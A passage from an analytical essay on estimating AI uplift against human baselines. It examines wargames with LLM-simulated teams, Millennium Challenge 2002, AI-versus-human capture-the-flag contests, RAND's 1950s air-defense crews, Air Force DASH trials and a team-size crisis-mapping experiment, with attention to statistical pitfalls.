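Each team played a committee of deputy cabinet officials advising the U.S. president. In the scenario, set in 2026, Chinese militia boats crowd an American carrier group near Taiwan and fire on a helicopter. In the first of two moves, the teams chose rules of engagement from seven options, which ranged from holding fire no matter what to letting a new AI weapon pick its own targets and fire. By the second move, the weapon has killed people on the Chinese boats. The teams could then choose any number of responses from a list that included diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations and invasion. The two moves together offered 21 actions.

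The second move starts the same way whatever a team decided in the first, because the president uses the weapon even if the team advised against it. This makes the record easy to reuse, since every team faced the same two problems. But a team's bad advice in the first move did not make the second any harder, so the record doesn't show how well teams recover from their own mistakes.

The researchers also used eight versions of the briefing, with about six human teams for each. The versions gave the weapon higher or lower accuracy, gave its crew more or less training, and said that China either did or did not want to escalate. Accuracy and training had no detectable effect on what the experts chose, so it is reasonable to pool all 48 teams for the first move. China's attitude did matter, which leaves about 24 comparable teams for the second move.

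The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now several generations old. Each received the human players' briefing as text, along with descriptions of six imaginary players based on the experts' survey answers. It then wrote the team's discussion, about 1,050 words per move, and chose actions. Each model played 80 games.

GPT-3.5, the weakest model, came closest to the experts. It chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as they did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. But a match only means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. If half of the human teams choose an action, a model's rate over 80 games can differ from theirs by about 18 percentage points before a standard test detects it. With more human teams, the same models would probably have matched on fewer actions.

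All three models were more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon, and more likely to increase defense production in the second move. The players the models simulated rarely disagreed with one another. Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or every player as an "aggressive sociopath", did not significantly change the models' choices.

Later accounts have simplified these results. For example, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of newer models in simulated nuclear crises, describes the earlier models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came close to the experts' level of aggression when they simulated a discussion first, and only GPT-4o tended to exceed it. The measure of aggression also includes deterrence and intelligence gathering.

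The designers made sure that the game had no best answer, so agreement with the experts measures how similar a team's choices are to theirs, not how good they are. An AI-assisted team that chose differently from all 48 teams might have done better or worse than they did. To find out, an evaluator could ask judges to score the written plans without telling them who produced each one. Forty-eight human plans are enough for a rough ranking. A plan that would beat 80% of all such teams would usually beat between 69% and 91% of these 48.

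### Newer models, fewer human teams

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. The tests used four crisis games that graduate students in the United States had already played. Each group of students represented one government, company or other organization and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round.

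In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second round, which only three of the games had, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

This may be weak evidence about the models' judgement, because the games had only about one student group per role, and nobody knows how often two groups in the same role would have agreed. If they would have agreed half the time, Gemini's 54% in the first round was as close to the students as another student group would have come. A record with many teams per role, like the one from the Taiwan game, lets an evaluator measure how much people differ.

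The AI side also needs repeated runs. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions. One game by one AI-assisted team is a sample of one, even if it is compared with games by 48 human teams.

### Five players are not a government

The teams in the Taiwan game averaged about 4.5 people. If one person with AI produced a plan as good as a typical team's, the uplift ratio would be about 4.5. The players represented the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies, which together employ well over a million people, but none of those employees took part. Using the agencies' total headcount as the baseline would credit AI with work that neither the team nor the person with AI did.

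Jones (1985), in *On Free-Form Gaming*, warned that games of this general type cannot adequately represent the staff work of a real national crisis and rarely follow a crisis from beginning to end. A player who ticks "Surge Domestic Defense Production" spends a few seconds on a decision that would occupy officials and factories for months. Because the record contains the decision but not the labour of carrying it out, it is a reasonable baseline for judgement but a poor one for the number of people an operation needs.

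The players also know that nobody will die and that they will keep their jobs, so they may take risks that real officials would not. This does not make the comparison unfair if the AI-assisted team plays under the same conditions. But a team that plans well in a game may not plan as well in a real crisis.

Some wargames include AI only as an assumption in the rules. For RAND's *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, researchers changed the rules of a commercial board game to give vehicles AI capabilities, and participants played one game with those capabilities and one baseline game. Comparing the two games can help planners think about how they might use the vehicles, but it can't measure uplift because the researchers decided how good the AI would be.

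### Millennium Challenge 2002

Larger exercises involve more of the people who do the work, but the organizers still decide what counts as a result. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations took part in that exercise. It combined live troops with computer simulations, and the National Security Archive (2024) puts its cost at $250 million. Blue, the American side, tested a new method of fighting short wars. Its opponent, Red, represented the forces of a rogue commander in the Persian Gulf, played by retired Marine general Paul Van Riper.

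Van Riper attacked first, early in the exercise. OODA Loop, a news site, reports that the fleet he attacked had 16 ships. General Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, later confirmed at a press briefing that Blue lost its fleet (transcript in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002).

The officers who controlled the exercise changed this result. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper reports that they ruled only four ships destroyed, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. A retired naval officer who had assessed the missile hits counted major warships and four amphibious ships among the losses. He then learned that a fault in the linked simulations had kept Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When he removed all hits by those missiles, the losses fell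 by only one ship. By Van Riper's account, the controllers reached their figure by working out the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise."

The rules also barred Red from starting any significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because Blue did not have enough staff for a full night shift. Two rule changes then let Blue, but not Red, start ground combat at night. On 29 July the exercise director began sending instructions directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. When Blue lacked the troops to take four islands, the controllers told Red to script a surrender on two of them. Blue also fired 67 more interceptor missiles than it could have had, even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

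Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the outcome, and gave practical reasons for the limits. For example, the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so the landings could not wait for chemical weapons to disperse. He said that in one forced raid the organizers cared less about who won than about how quickly the commander could plan. He also gave reasons to doubt Red's early success. Live ships had to stay in approved training lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved the rest of the fleet there too, well within Red's reach. Staff had also switched off some of the simulated ships' defenses because they kept firing at civilian traffic.

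Both men were defending their own conduct, but their accounts are largely compatible. Blue lost its fleet partly because of where the simulation put it, and Blue's later progress depended partly on the controllers. The controllers' rulings could therefore determine whether AI seemed to help or hurt. If an AI-assisted staff played Blue today and lost six ships, it would look much better than the 2002 staff if the baseline were the fleet's loss in the simulation, but worse if the baseline were the controllers' count of four ships lost.

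The headcount depends just as much on who is counted. The figure of 13,500 includes troops in the live exercises. Kernan also mentioned a core headquarters group of 55 specialists, and more than 400 planners and commanders who stayed in contact with the Blue commander during the final planning of the landings. These groups are about 2,700, 11 and 80 times the size of an AI-assisted planning staff of five. The group of 400 is probably the best match for planning work, although some of its members also commanded units.

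Before 2024, anyone who used the exercise as a baseline lacked most of Van Riper's evidence. According to the National Security Archive, the Pentagon released part of his report eleven years after a researcher requested it.

### Contests with a score

Contests with automatic scoring need no umpire to decide who did well. In a capture-the-flag contest, for example, each computer security challenge hides a string of text called a flag, and a team scores by finding and submitting it. This makes output matching simple.

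*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two contests from March 2025 in which Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, arranged for AI agents to compete with human teams. CAI was the best agent in both. At the AI vs. Humans contest, it solved 19 of 20 challenges and finished 20th of 403 registered teams. At Cyber Apocalypse a week later, it solved 20 of 62 challenges and finished 859th of 8,129 teams.

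Many of the registered teams solved nothing. Only 158 teams in the first contest and 3,994 in the second solved at least one challenge, and leaving out the others makes the agents' results look much worse:

| Agent and contest | Solved | Rank | Position among registered teams | Position among active teams |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CAI, AI vs. Humans | 19 of 20 | 20 | top 5.0% | top 12.7% |
| CAI, Cyber Apocalypse | 20 of 62 | 859 | top 10.6% | top 21.5% |
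| Palisade's Claude Code agent, Cyber Apocalypse | 5 of 62 | 2,496 | top 30.7% | top 62.5% |
| Palisade's React&Plan agent, Cyber Apocalypse | 2 of 62 | 3,199 | top 39.4% | top 80.1% |

The last row shows how counting every registered team can inflate an agent's ranking. An agent that solved two of 62 challenges finished ahead of 61% of registered teams, but ahead of only 20% of teams that solved at least one challenge. However, leaving out every team with no score overstates human performance, because some of those teams presumably tried and failed. The fairest comparison group would be all teams that opened at least one challenge.

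An agent's rank also depends on when it is measured. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that CAI stood sixth overall out of 403, in the top 1.5%, during the first three hours, after which its developers paused it. CAI later fell to 20th, which *CAI* (2025) attributes to its never finding the last flag. The same performance can therefore rank anywhere from the top 1.5% to the top 12.7%, depending on when the evaluator checks and which teams are counted.

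The choice of challenges also affected the result. For the first contest, the organizers chose types of challenge that agents could solve without connecting to other machines, and set the difficulty so that an earlier agent would solve about half of them. About two-thirds of the challenges at Cyber Apocalypse required connecting to other machines, which Palisade had not designed its own agents to do.

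### From a rank to a headcount

CAI finished ahead of 7,270 teams at Cyber Apocalypse, but it did not do the work of 7,270 teams, because they were all attempting the same problems. A more useful question is how many human teams an organizer would have to recruit to have an even chance that at least one did as well. If a share p of teams do at least as well as the AI, and the organizer picks teams at random, that number is

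$$k=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

Registered teams averaged 2.3 players. If only active teams are counted, p is 0.215 and k is about 3 teams, or about 7 people. If all registered teams are counted, p is 0.106 and k is about 6 teams, or about 14 people. The organizer would need fewer people if the recruited teams shared their flags.

The AI entries also took human work. Petrov and Volkov report that CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their design, while another entrant spent 17 hours and also solved 19 of the 20 challenges in the first contest. Three people competing for all 48 hours without sleep would work only 144 hours. Because the developers can reuse their agent, only part of those 500 hours should count toward a single contest, just as only part of the work of building Maven should count toward one targeting cell. The sources also differ on whether people were involved during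 the contest. Petrov and Volkov call the agents fully autonomous, but the developers write in *CAI* that theirs was "mostly autonomous", with minimal human supervision.

Contests can also provide a measure of how long people worked, which the wargame records lack. Hack The Box, which ran both contests, measures the time a typical participant takes from opening a challenge to submitting its flag. From these times, Petrov and Volkov estimate that the agents had a 50% chance of solving challenges that took people about an hour. The measure leaves out people who gave up, so it understates the human labour behind each solved challenge. It can also overstate that labour, because it includes any breaks people take after opening a challenge.

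### Old scenarios in the training data

The March 2025 ranks apply to agents built on models from that time, so a newer system would need a new test. An evaluator could save money by giving it the old challenges and comparing its score with the recorded human scores. But if contestants have since published their solutions, the new model may have trained on them. It could then repeat answers that the human teams had to work out, which would make the uplift estimate too high.

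Recorded wargames may also be in a model's training data. Lamparth and colleagues printed the whole Taiwan scenario with its list of options, and put their data online. A model trained since then may choose as the experts did because it has already seen what they chose. An AI system could warn Blue about Van Riper's attack in Millennium Challenge because the attack is famous, but Blue's staff in 2002 had no such warning.

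A recorded wargame or contest is a safer baseline if its scenario became public only after the model's training data ended and the system cannot search the web during the test. Otherwise, an evaluator can write new challenges of similar difficulty and give the old and new sets to the AI-assisted team and to a few human teams that have not seen either. Suppose the AI-assisted team solves 80% of the old challenges and 60% of the new ones, while the human teams solve 50% and 45%. The human teams do 5 points worse on the new set because it is harder, so about 15 points of the AI-assisted team's 20-point drop probably come from answers in the training data.

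Wargames without scores are harder to correct this way, because changing the scenario enough to make it unfamiliar also makes the old human choices less comparable. Organizers may then have to recruit new human players, as the Air Force did when it compared human planners with AI tools in 2025.

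## Small command crews: RAND's air-defense laboratory and the Air Force's 2025 trials

New players are also a problem, because people get better at an exercise the longer they practise it. The Air Force's planners in 2025 had an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. In the early 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit that advised the Air Force, kept crews at a simulated air-defense station for weeks. The crews ended up handling several times their initial load, mostly by changing how they worked.

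### An air-defense station behind a pool hall

In 1950 the psychologist John Kennedy proposed that RAND study how groups behave when they work with complex machines. RAND was short of space, so it put the laboratory at the back of the Santa Monica Billiard Room, according to *The System Builders* (1981), Baum's history of the company that grew out of this work. Kennedy's team built a near-copy of the Air Force's direction center at Tacoma, Washington, in the laboratory, with partial models of three early-warning stations that reported to the center.

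The crew of a direction center had to find hostile aircraft among ordinary traffic and send fighters after them. RAND's *Cogwheel* (1955), which describes a film about one of the laboratory crews, shows how that crew divided the work. Some men read positions off the radar scopes, and others plotted them on a large upright board. An identification section decided which tracks were unknown, and a director guided the fighters. A senior director gave the order to attack.

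The researchers used a real room and crew but simulated the aircraft and the rest of the air-defense network. A machine printed the echoes from each radar sweep as patterns of 1s and 8s on continuous paper, which moved forward every 30 seconds in a backlit box. Eight scopes running for 100 minutes therefore needed 8 × 200 = 1,600 printed displays, matching Baum's figure. The crew also received about 80 teletype messages at set times, and the researchers worked from maps, lists and scripts that had to agree with the radar picture.

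Calculating the roughly 800 flights in an exercise took 1,500 hours of work by people and machines and filled 80,000 punched cards. This preparation took more than 20 times as many hours as a 100-minute session, on which a crew of 40 spends about 67 person-hours. The researchers could reuse the flights, however, and producing the inputs for another exercise from the same library took 25 hours of machine time.

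Chapman (1957), in *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory*, explains that a script was good enough because the crew's actions had little effect on the problem it faced. A bomber's route did not depend on how well the crew tracked it, so the researchers could compute the flights in advance. The outcome depended on the crew only when a fighter reached the bomber, and the experimenters then worked out the duel by hand. The same method would fail for an operation in which the opponent watches the crew and changes plan in response.

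### Crews that kept improving

The laboratory ran four crews. Marzocco (1956), in *The Story of SDD*, an internal RAND history, gives their dates:

| Run | Start | Length | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey | 4 February 1952 | 18 weeks | 28 college students |
| Cowboy | January 1953 | about 5 weeks | Air Force |
| Cobra | February 1954 | 5 weeks | Air Force |
| Cogwheel | 17 June 1954 | 2 weeks | Air Force, 40 men |

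Chapman, who helped run the laboratory, later summarized this as four experiments of about forty men and six weeks each. His summary only loosely matches the table, and the differences matter for a baseline because a crew with two weeks of practice may be far behind one with 18.

The researchers made the problems harder as each crew improved. In the second run, the men worked eight hours a day and the difficulty went up at intervals. According to Marzocco, they learned to cope with problems that would have been impossible without such training. Chapman says the load increased "several fold" overall but gives no exact figure. He says the crews learned to tell important information from unimportant and to take shortcuts in processing it. He attributes this to realistic practice and knowing their results. After each session, the crew received a report on its performance, discussed what had gone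 wrong and agreed on changes to its procedures.

He writes only that the explanation "seems" to lie there. His caution is warranted because he describes no crew that practised without the reports, so it is hard to say how much the reports helped beyond practice alone.

Baum writes that the students in the first crew could handle the problem however hard the researchers made it, and that they outperformed the Air Force professionals the researchers had observed in the field. The comparison wasn't controlled, since the professionals were working at their own stations on whatever traffic came along. Baum was also writing the history of a company that had made its name by selling this kind of training. But if he is even roughly right that a few weeks of organized practice can lift students above working professionals, then the professionals' normal performance is well below what the same number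 of people can do. That is a problem for anyone who wants to use an existing organization as the baseline.

The crews took the exercises seriously, which makes their results more believable. *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments* (Chapman, Kennedy and colleagues, 1959) describes bad dreams about attackers getting through, in a passage that Baum quotes. One officer broke his leg stepping off a platform during an attack, and the researchers didn't notice for ten minutes because the crew kept working. He came back the next day in a cast.

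### The day of measurement

A human baseline is therefore a curve rather than a number, and so is the performance of people with AI. Let H(d) be the load that an unassisted crew can handle on day d of its practice, and A(d) the load for an AI-assisted crew of the same size. The measured gain is

$$r=\frac{A(d_1)}{H(d_2)},$$

and it depends on both days. Suppose the unassisted crew can follow 20 aircraft on its first day and 60 on its last, while the assisted crew goes from 80 to 120. These numbers are invented, though tripling is in line with what Chapman reports.

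| AI-assisted crew | Unassisted crew | Gain |
|---|---|---:|
| First day (80) | Last day (60) | 1.3 |
| Last day (120) | Last day (60) | 2 |
| First day (80) | First day (20) | 4 |
| Last day (120) | First day (20) | 6 |

The same two crews give anything from 1.3 to 6. (These are ratios of output; the headcount ratios may lie further apart.)

The second row is the right one for a claim that a small team has replaced an established organization, because the organization has had practice. The third row suits an emergency that nobody has prepared for. The last row is the one to worry about because it can arise unintentionally. For example, a company might develop a tool over months with a few people who get to know it well, then bring in outsiders for an afternoon as the human comparison.

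In a before-and-after study, gains from practice can also look like gains from technology. If the Air Force had installed a new plotting device in the first week of one of RAND's runs and compared the crew's capacity that week with its capacity in the fifth, the device would have seemed to multiply the crew's output.

RAND's practice of raising the load until the crew struggles is worth copying because it finds the load at which each crew fails. If aircraft arrive at a fixed rate that crews with and without AI can both manage, both will score close to 100% and the AI will appear to add nothing. This is also fairly cheap for an organizational experiment. Forty people for five weeks is about 46 person-months, or $460,000 at $10,000 a month, so ten such crews would cost $4.6 million, plus the cost of the simulation.

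Automation does not necessarily reduce headcount. The Air Force next replaced the manual direction centers with SAGE, a network of large computers that processed radar data and helped guide weapons, and Marzocco writes that the change increased the need for personnel. A SAGE crew had more than a hundred officers and airmen, counting only those in air-defense jobs, and RAND expected to need about 50 programmers at each site during installation. The Air Force was also asking the centers to do more, with faster bombers in mind, so the increase doesn't mean that SAGE made people less productive. Comparing crew sizes alone would leave out both the added work and the programmers.

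### DASH-2: 16 minutes against eight seconds

The Air Force calls its recent experiments DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The second took place in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025. Six teams from industry and one from the Air Force had two weeks to build software to help operators choose a weapon for a given target. Henley reports in the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that the developers first watched crews do the job without machine help and then designed tools based on what they saw.

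Major General Robert Claude gave reporters the figures that became the headline. People using traditional methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) turned this into a 400-fold difference in speed. The arithmetic is right:

$$\frac{960\text{ s}/3}{8\text{ s}/10}=\frac{320\text{ s per plan}}{0.8\text{ s per plan}}=400.$$

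Of that 400, a factor of 120 comes from finishing sooner and a factor of 3.3 from producing more plans. A commander who needs one good plan benefits from the speed, but perhaps not much from the extra plans.

Claude also said that some of the AI's plans would not work, though the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of a plan that assigned an infrared weapon without allowing for cloud. Henley, however, writes that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". Both statements can be true if the human plans had faults too, but no public account gives the error rates needed to check this.

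If half of the AI's plans failed and every human plan worked, the software would still be 200 times as fast per working plan. Checking the plans reduces its advantage far more. Claude expected that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to confirm that each plan was viable. If that takes a minute per plan, ten plans take 608 seconds rather than eight, and the advantage falls from 400 times to about 5 times. If it takes two minutes, the advantage is 2.6 times.

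The final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the tools, so somebody presumably timed how long people took to check the plans. But the eight seconds is only the time the software took to generate the plans. Measuring uplift requires the time a person needed to choose a plan with the software's help.

Henley reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, and reading them at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes. Plans that nobody has time to read resemble the extra lines of code in Demirer and colleagues' study, which led to few extra releases.

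According to the official account, the machines also generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, which doesn't fit easily with the other figures. At Claude's rate, a human crew would produce about 11 plans in an hour, and 30 times that is around 340, not 6,000. The factor of 30 may describe a typical tool rather than the two most prolific ones, or the two officials may have defined "option" differently.

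These speed ratios alone don't give a headcount, because the number of people needed also depends on the deadline. Four hundred crews working side by side could produce plans 400 times as fast as one crew, but their first plan would still take several minutes. A commander who can wait 20 minutes may need only one unassisted crew.

### DASH-3: one hour outside the comfort zone

In the third experiment, in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to make broader plans for problems such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a disabled Navy vessel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. AI systems took less than a minute, and the best reached 97%.

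| | People | AI | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minutes to generate plans | 19 | under 1 | over 19 |
| Share viable | 48% | 97% | 2 |
| Minutes per viable plan | 40 | about 1 | about 38 |

The last row assumes that both sides produced the same number of plans per attempt, and that the tool with the 97% score was among those that finished within a minute. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said the machines were "up to 90%" faster, but cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves nearly two minutes, not less than one.

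Ohlund acknowledged the limits of the comparison in a later interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training and gave them an hour to solve problems that mixed air, sea, space and electronic warfare. Most participants knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also worked with unclassified imitations of their usual networks and data.

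Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included tables of missiles and jammers. The organizers deliberately put people under pressure, and people forgot parts of the briefing. This is a fair test of who copes better with an unfamiliar crisis, which a war may well present. But it is a poor estimate of what a trained staff can do with its own systems, and RAND's crews suggest that training could make a large difference. Suppose a few weeks of practice halved the operators' time to 9.5 minutes and raised the viable share to 80%. They would then need about 12 minutes per viable plan instead of 40, and the advantage of the best tool would fall from 38 to less than 12.

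To prepare the inputs for its software, the company behind the 97% had converted all the data to a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts of the briefing. How much time this adds to the AI side depends on how often the company would have to repeat the work. If five people spent a week on it, their 200 hours would add ten hours a plan over 20 plans, far more than the human crews took, but only 36 seconds a plan over 20,000. For a new kind of crisis, with fresh data in inconsistent formats, the ten-hour figure may be closer.

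The tools would also have improved with more time. In DASH-2, according to Henley, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. So an evaluator who gives the human crews more practice should also give the developers more time to improve the tools, and report how the performance of both changes over time.

### The best tool against the typical crew

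The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% describes human performance in general, so comparing them inflates the gap.

Part of the top score is luck. Suppose all seven teams had built equally good software, each producing viable plans 80% of the time, and the judges scored 20 plans from each. The best of the seven would still score about 91% on average, because at least one is likely to score well above 80% by chance. In a second test on new problems, the same tool would score 80% on average.

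The rest of the gap reflects real differences that the human side didn't get to use. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of seven is expected to score

$$\mu+1.35\,\sigma.$$

If an average of 48% of human crews' plans were viable, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between crews, the best of seven crews would score about 68%. The best tool's share would then be twice the average crew's but only 1.4 times the best crew's.

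Reporting the best tool can still be defended, because the Air Force can buy that tool and copy it to every headquarters, which it can't do with its best crew. I doubt a buyer would care much about the six tools that lost. But this only justifies using the best tool's true performance, and measuring that requires a second set of problems that played no part in choosing the tool.

The public accounts of DASH-3 omit the size of a crew, the number of crews and the number of plans, so readers can't work out the labour behind each plan or the uncertainty in the scores. If a score of 48% came from 12 viable plans out of 25, the true rate might lie anywhere from about 30% to 67%. If it came from 250 plans, the range would be 42% to 54%, or somewhat wider, since plans by the same crew tend to share faults. The accounts also omit who judged the plans, what counted as viable, and whether the judges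 knew which plans came from software. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on performance and workload during DASH-2, so better figures for that experiment probably exist.

### What a script leaves out

A laboratory crew can represent a real crew of the same size quite well. Chapman says that RAND's station matched a real one man for man and ran in real time. It did not represent the country's roughly 150 other radar stations, although messages from a few of them arrived during every session. The human headcount for such an exercise is 40, however large the simulated network is. Dividing the whole network's staff by the size of a small AI-assisted crew would repeat the mistake that may underlie the Maven claim.

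Scripted neighbours also hand over tracks on schedule, never dispute who is responsible for an aircraft, and never wait for an absent superior. A real organization of several hundred people loses a lot of time to such delays and disputes, so a baseline built from one crew and a script makes large organizations look more efficient than they are. That would make the uplift ratio too low if the small AI-assisted team truly did without the other departments.

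If the small team still has to deal with other headquarters, leaving them out creates the opposite bias and overstates the team's speed advantage. In DASH-2, people took 16 minutes and the software took eight seconds, a factor of 120. Adding half an hour of waiting for another headquarters to both times makes them 46 minutes and just over 30 minutes, a factor of 1.5. Breaking Defense reports that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how plans are made. If all 13 steps took equally long and only this one became 400 times as fast, the whole process would speed up by about 8%.

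A laboratory crew also stays together for the whole run, so it keeps whatever shortcuts it discovers. At an ordinary base, people leave for new postings and their replacements have to learn the shortcuts again. The performance plateau that a stable crew reaches after five weeks is therefore probably higher than a real unit's average.

Experimenters can put some of this friction back. In DASH-3 the simulation could not handle weather properly, so people announced its effects, for example by declaring an airfield closed. They could as easily announce that a message had gone astray or that the liaison officer had left. But somebody must then decide how often such things happen, and those decisions may determine the result, much as the controllers' rulings did in Millennium Challenge. RAND's psychologists had a similar problem. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historian's account of the laboratory,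 describes how they had to intervene constantly in the system they were trying to observe to keep the simulation going.

RAND made up for the missing people differently in a later laboratory that studied Air Force supply. Each of the few participants stood for many real people, and events ran faster than real time. This method can simulate months of work by a large organization, but it leaves out much of what comes with the organization's size, such as misunderstandings among twenty clerks when one person stands for all of them.

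### Hiring the organization for a few weeks

Another possibility is to hire the people, but only briefly. *Flash Organizations* (Valentine et al., 2017) describes software that assembles freelancers from the internet into a temporary organization with defined roles, teams and a hierarchy. Members can propose changes to the structure during the work, through a process modelled on how programmers propose changes to code. The researchers used it for product design, software development and game production, all of which are too open-ended to divide into small tasks in advance.

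For an uplift study, this would restore the hand-offs and disputes that a script removes. Two hundred people working for six weeks would use about 276 person-months and cost roughly $2.8 million at $10,000 per person-month, compared with $6 million for the three-month organizations considered at the start. Evaluators would have to record hours as well as names, since freelancers may work on a project for only part of the week.

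The method suits work that people can do on a computer and deliver as files. It would not help with a targeting cell, which needs security clearances and access to military networks. A flash organization also starts near the bottom of the learning curve. To see how far the first project understates what its members can do, an evaluator could hire the same people for several projects in a row and check whether the later ones took less labour.

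Freelancers in 2017 had no chatbots, so records of their projects may be a cleaner baseline than a new experiment, if those records still include the hours worked and the finished products.

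## Scaling up from small teams: the crisis-mapping experiment

Even a temporary organization of 200 freelancers would cost millions of dollars. A cheaper approach is to measure small teams of several sizes and extrapolate how output grows with headcount to sizes too expensive to test. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) measured teams of 1 to 32 people on a realistic job, mapping the damage from a typhoon. Their experiment shows what such measurements can provide and how hard it is to extrapolate from 32 people to 500.

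### An hour with 1,567 tweets

Typhoon Pablo struck the Philippines on 4 December 2012. The United Nations' humanitarian office asked for a map of the damage, and volunteers from the Standby Task Force, an online crisis-mapping organization, built one from tweets. In August 2014 Mao and colleagues gave the same 1,567 tweets to people with no experience of making such maps.

The researchers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. Almost 1,300 workers completed a tutorial. The researchers invited random members of this pool to one of five one-hour sessions and randomly assigned each person to a team size. 258 people completed the task in 47 teams. Eighteen of these "teams" were people working alone, and the rest were 11 pairs, six teams of four, and four teams each of 8, 16 and 32.

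Each team had to find tweets that reported specific damage, such as a washed-out bridge, then record the type and location of each event and check the records for mistakes. Members shared a table, a map and chat rooms, but had no leader and no instructions on how to divide the work. Pay for a full hour ranged from $6 to $15, depending on the team's score and how long each person had been active.

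To score the maps, the researchers pooled every team's reports and removed duplicates and anything they could not verify, which left 49 events. A team's *precision* P is the share of its reported events that were correct, and its *recall* Q is the share of the 49 that it found. The main score combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2PQ}{P+Q}.$$

A team that reported 30 events and got 21 of them right would have a precision of 0.70, a recall of 0.43 and a score of 0.53.

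### Less effort each, better maps together

People in larger teams worked less. Mao and colleagues measured effort by counting each person's actions and weighting each action by the average time that type took. In the largest teams, the average person put in about 30% less effort than people working alone. They also chose easier work. The time they spent classifying events fell by about half, while the time spent sorting tweets, which could mean just clicking a delete button, rose by about half. Psychologists call the drop in effort *social loafing*, and it happened here even though the pay discouraged it.

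A team of 32 therefore put in about as much effort as 22 people working alone. If effort per person falls by the same proportion each time the team doubles in size, total effort grows as team size to the power 0.9.

Larger teams still made better maps, although many of their members complained that there were too many people to coordinate and that smaller teams would have done better. Since some people arrived late or stopped working for a while, the researchers compared scores with the hours people had worked. A curve that flattens fitted slightly better than a straight line, but the flattening was not statistically significant (p was about 0.15). So it is unclear from this experiment whether returns diminish at all in teams of up to 32 people, and an extrapolation to larger teams depends on the answer.

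The researchers also built synthetic teams by pooling the reports of people who had worked alone. The pooled reports covered more of the 49 events than a real team's map, but contained everyone's mistakes. The synthetic teams generally scored higher than real teams below about eight person-hours. With 16 or more people, the real teams averaged 0.535 and the synthetic ones 0.348.

On this task, a baseline built by adding up individuals' records would have overstated the performance of small human teams and understated that of large ones by about a third. The figure for large teams is shaky because only 18 people worked alone, so synthetic teams of 16 or more had nearly the same members. One extra person removing duplicates and errors might also have closed much of the gap.

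The score is also hard to extrapolate from because it can't go above 1. Suppose a person working alone scored 0.1. A team of 32 could score at most ten times as much, so the scaling exponent β would be at most 0.66, however well the team worked together. The paper reports no β, and one fitted to these scores would partly reflect the test's ceiling. An evaluator who wants to extrapolate needs a task with more work than the largest team can finish, scored on a scale with no upper limit.

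### The volunteers who had done the real job

The largest teams scored about as well as the Standby Task Force had in 2012. The Task Force registered 32 volunteers, of whom 18 appear by name in its list of tagged tweets, and it worked for 12 hours. That is 216 to 384 person-hours. A team in the experiment used at most 32, so the experimental teams seem to have needed a seventh to a twelfth of the labour.

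Nobody in the experiment had a chatbot. If they had, an evaluator using the Task Force as an external baseline could easily have credited the chatbot with the whole difference.

A co-founder of the Task Force explained in iRevolutions' *How Can Digital Humanitarians Best Organize for Disaster Response?* that the volunteers had spent most of the 12 hours getting a new program adapted to their needs, testing it and putting it online. They also had to collect and filter the tweets with an early version of another tool, whereas the experimental teams received the tweets ready to use. If the volunteers spent only two of the 12 hours on mapping, they used 36 to 64 person-hours, and the labour ratio falls to between 1 and 2. Mao replied in the comments that an appendix to the paper listed why the comparison was inexact. The co-founder answered that such a prominent comparison needed the caveats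 beside it.

The scoring also worked against the volunteers. The 49 events came from the experimental teams' reports, so a real event that only the Task Force had found would count as a mistake. The United Nations had asked for pictures and videos of damage, and the Task Force had listed tweets rather than events. The researchers therefore had to convert its spreadsheet, which had gaps, before they could score it.

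### From eight people to 215

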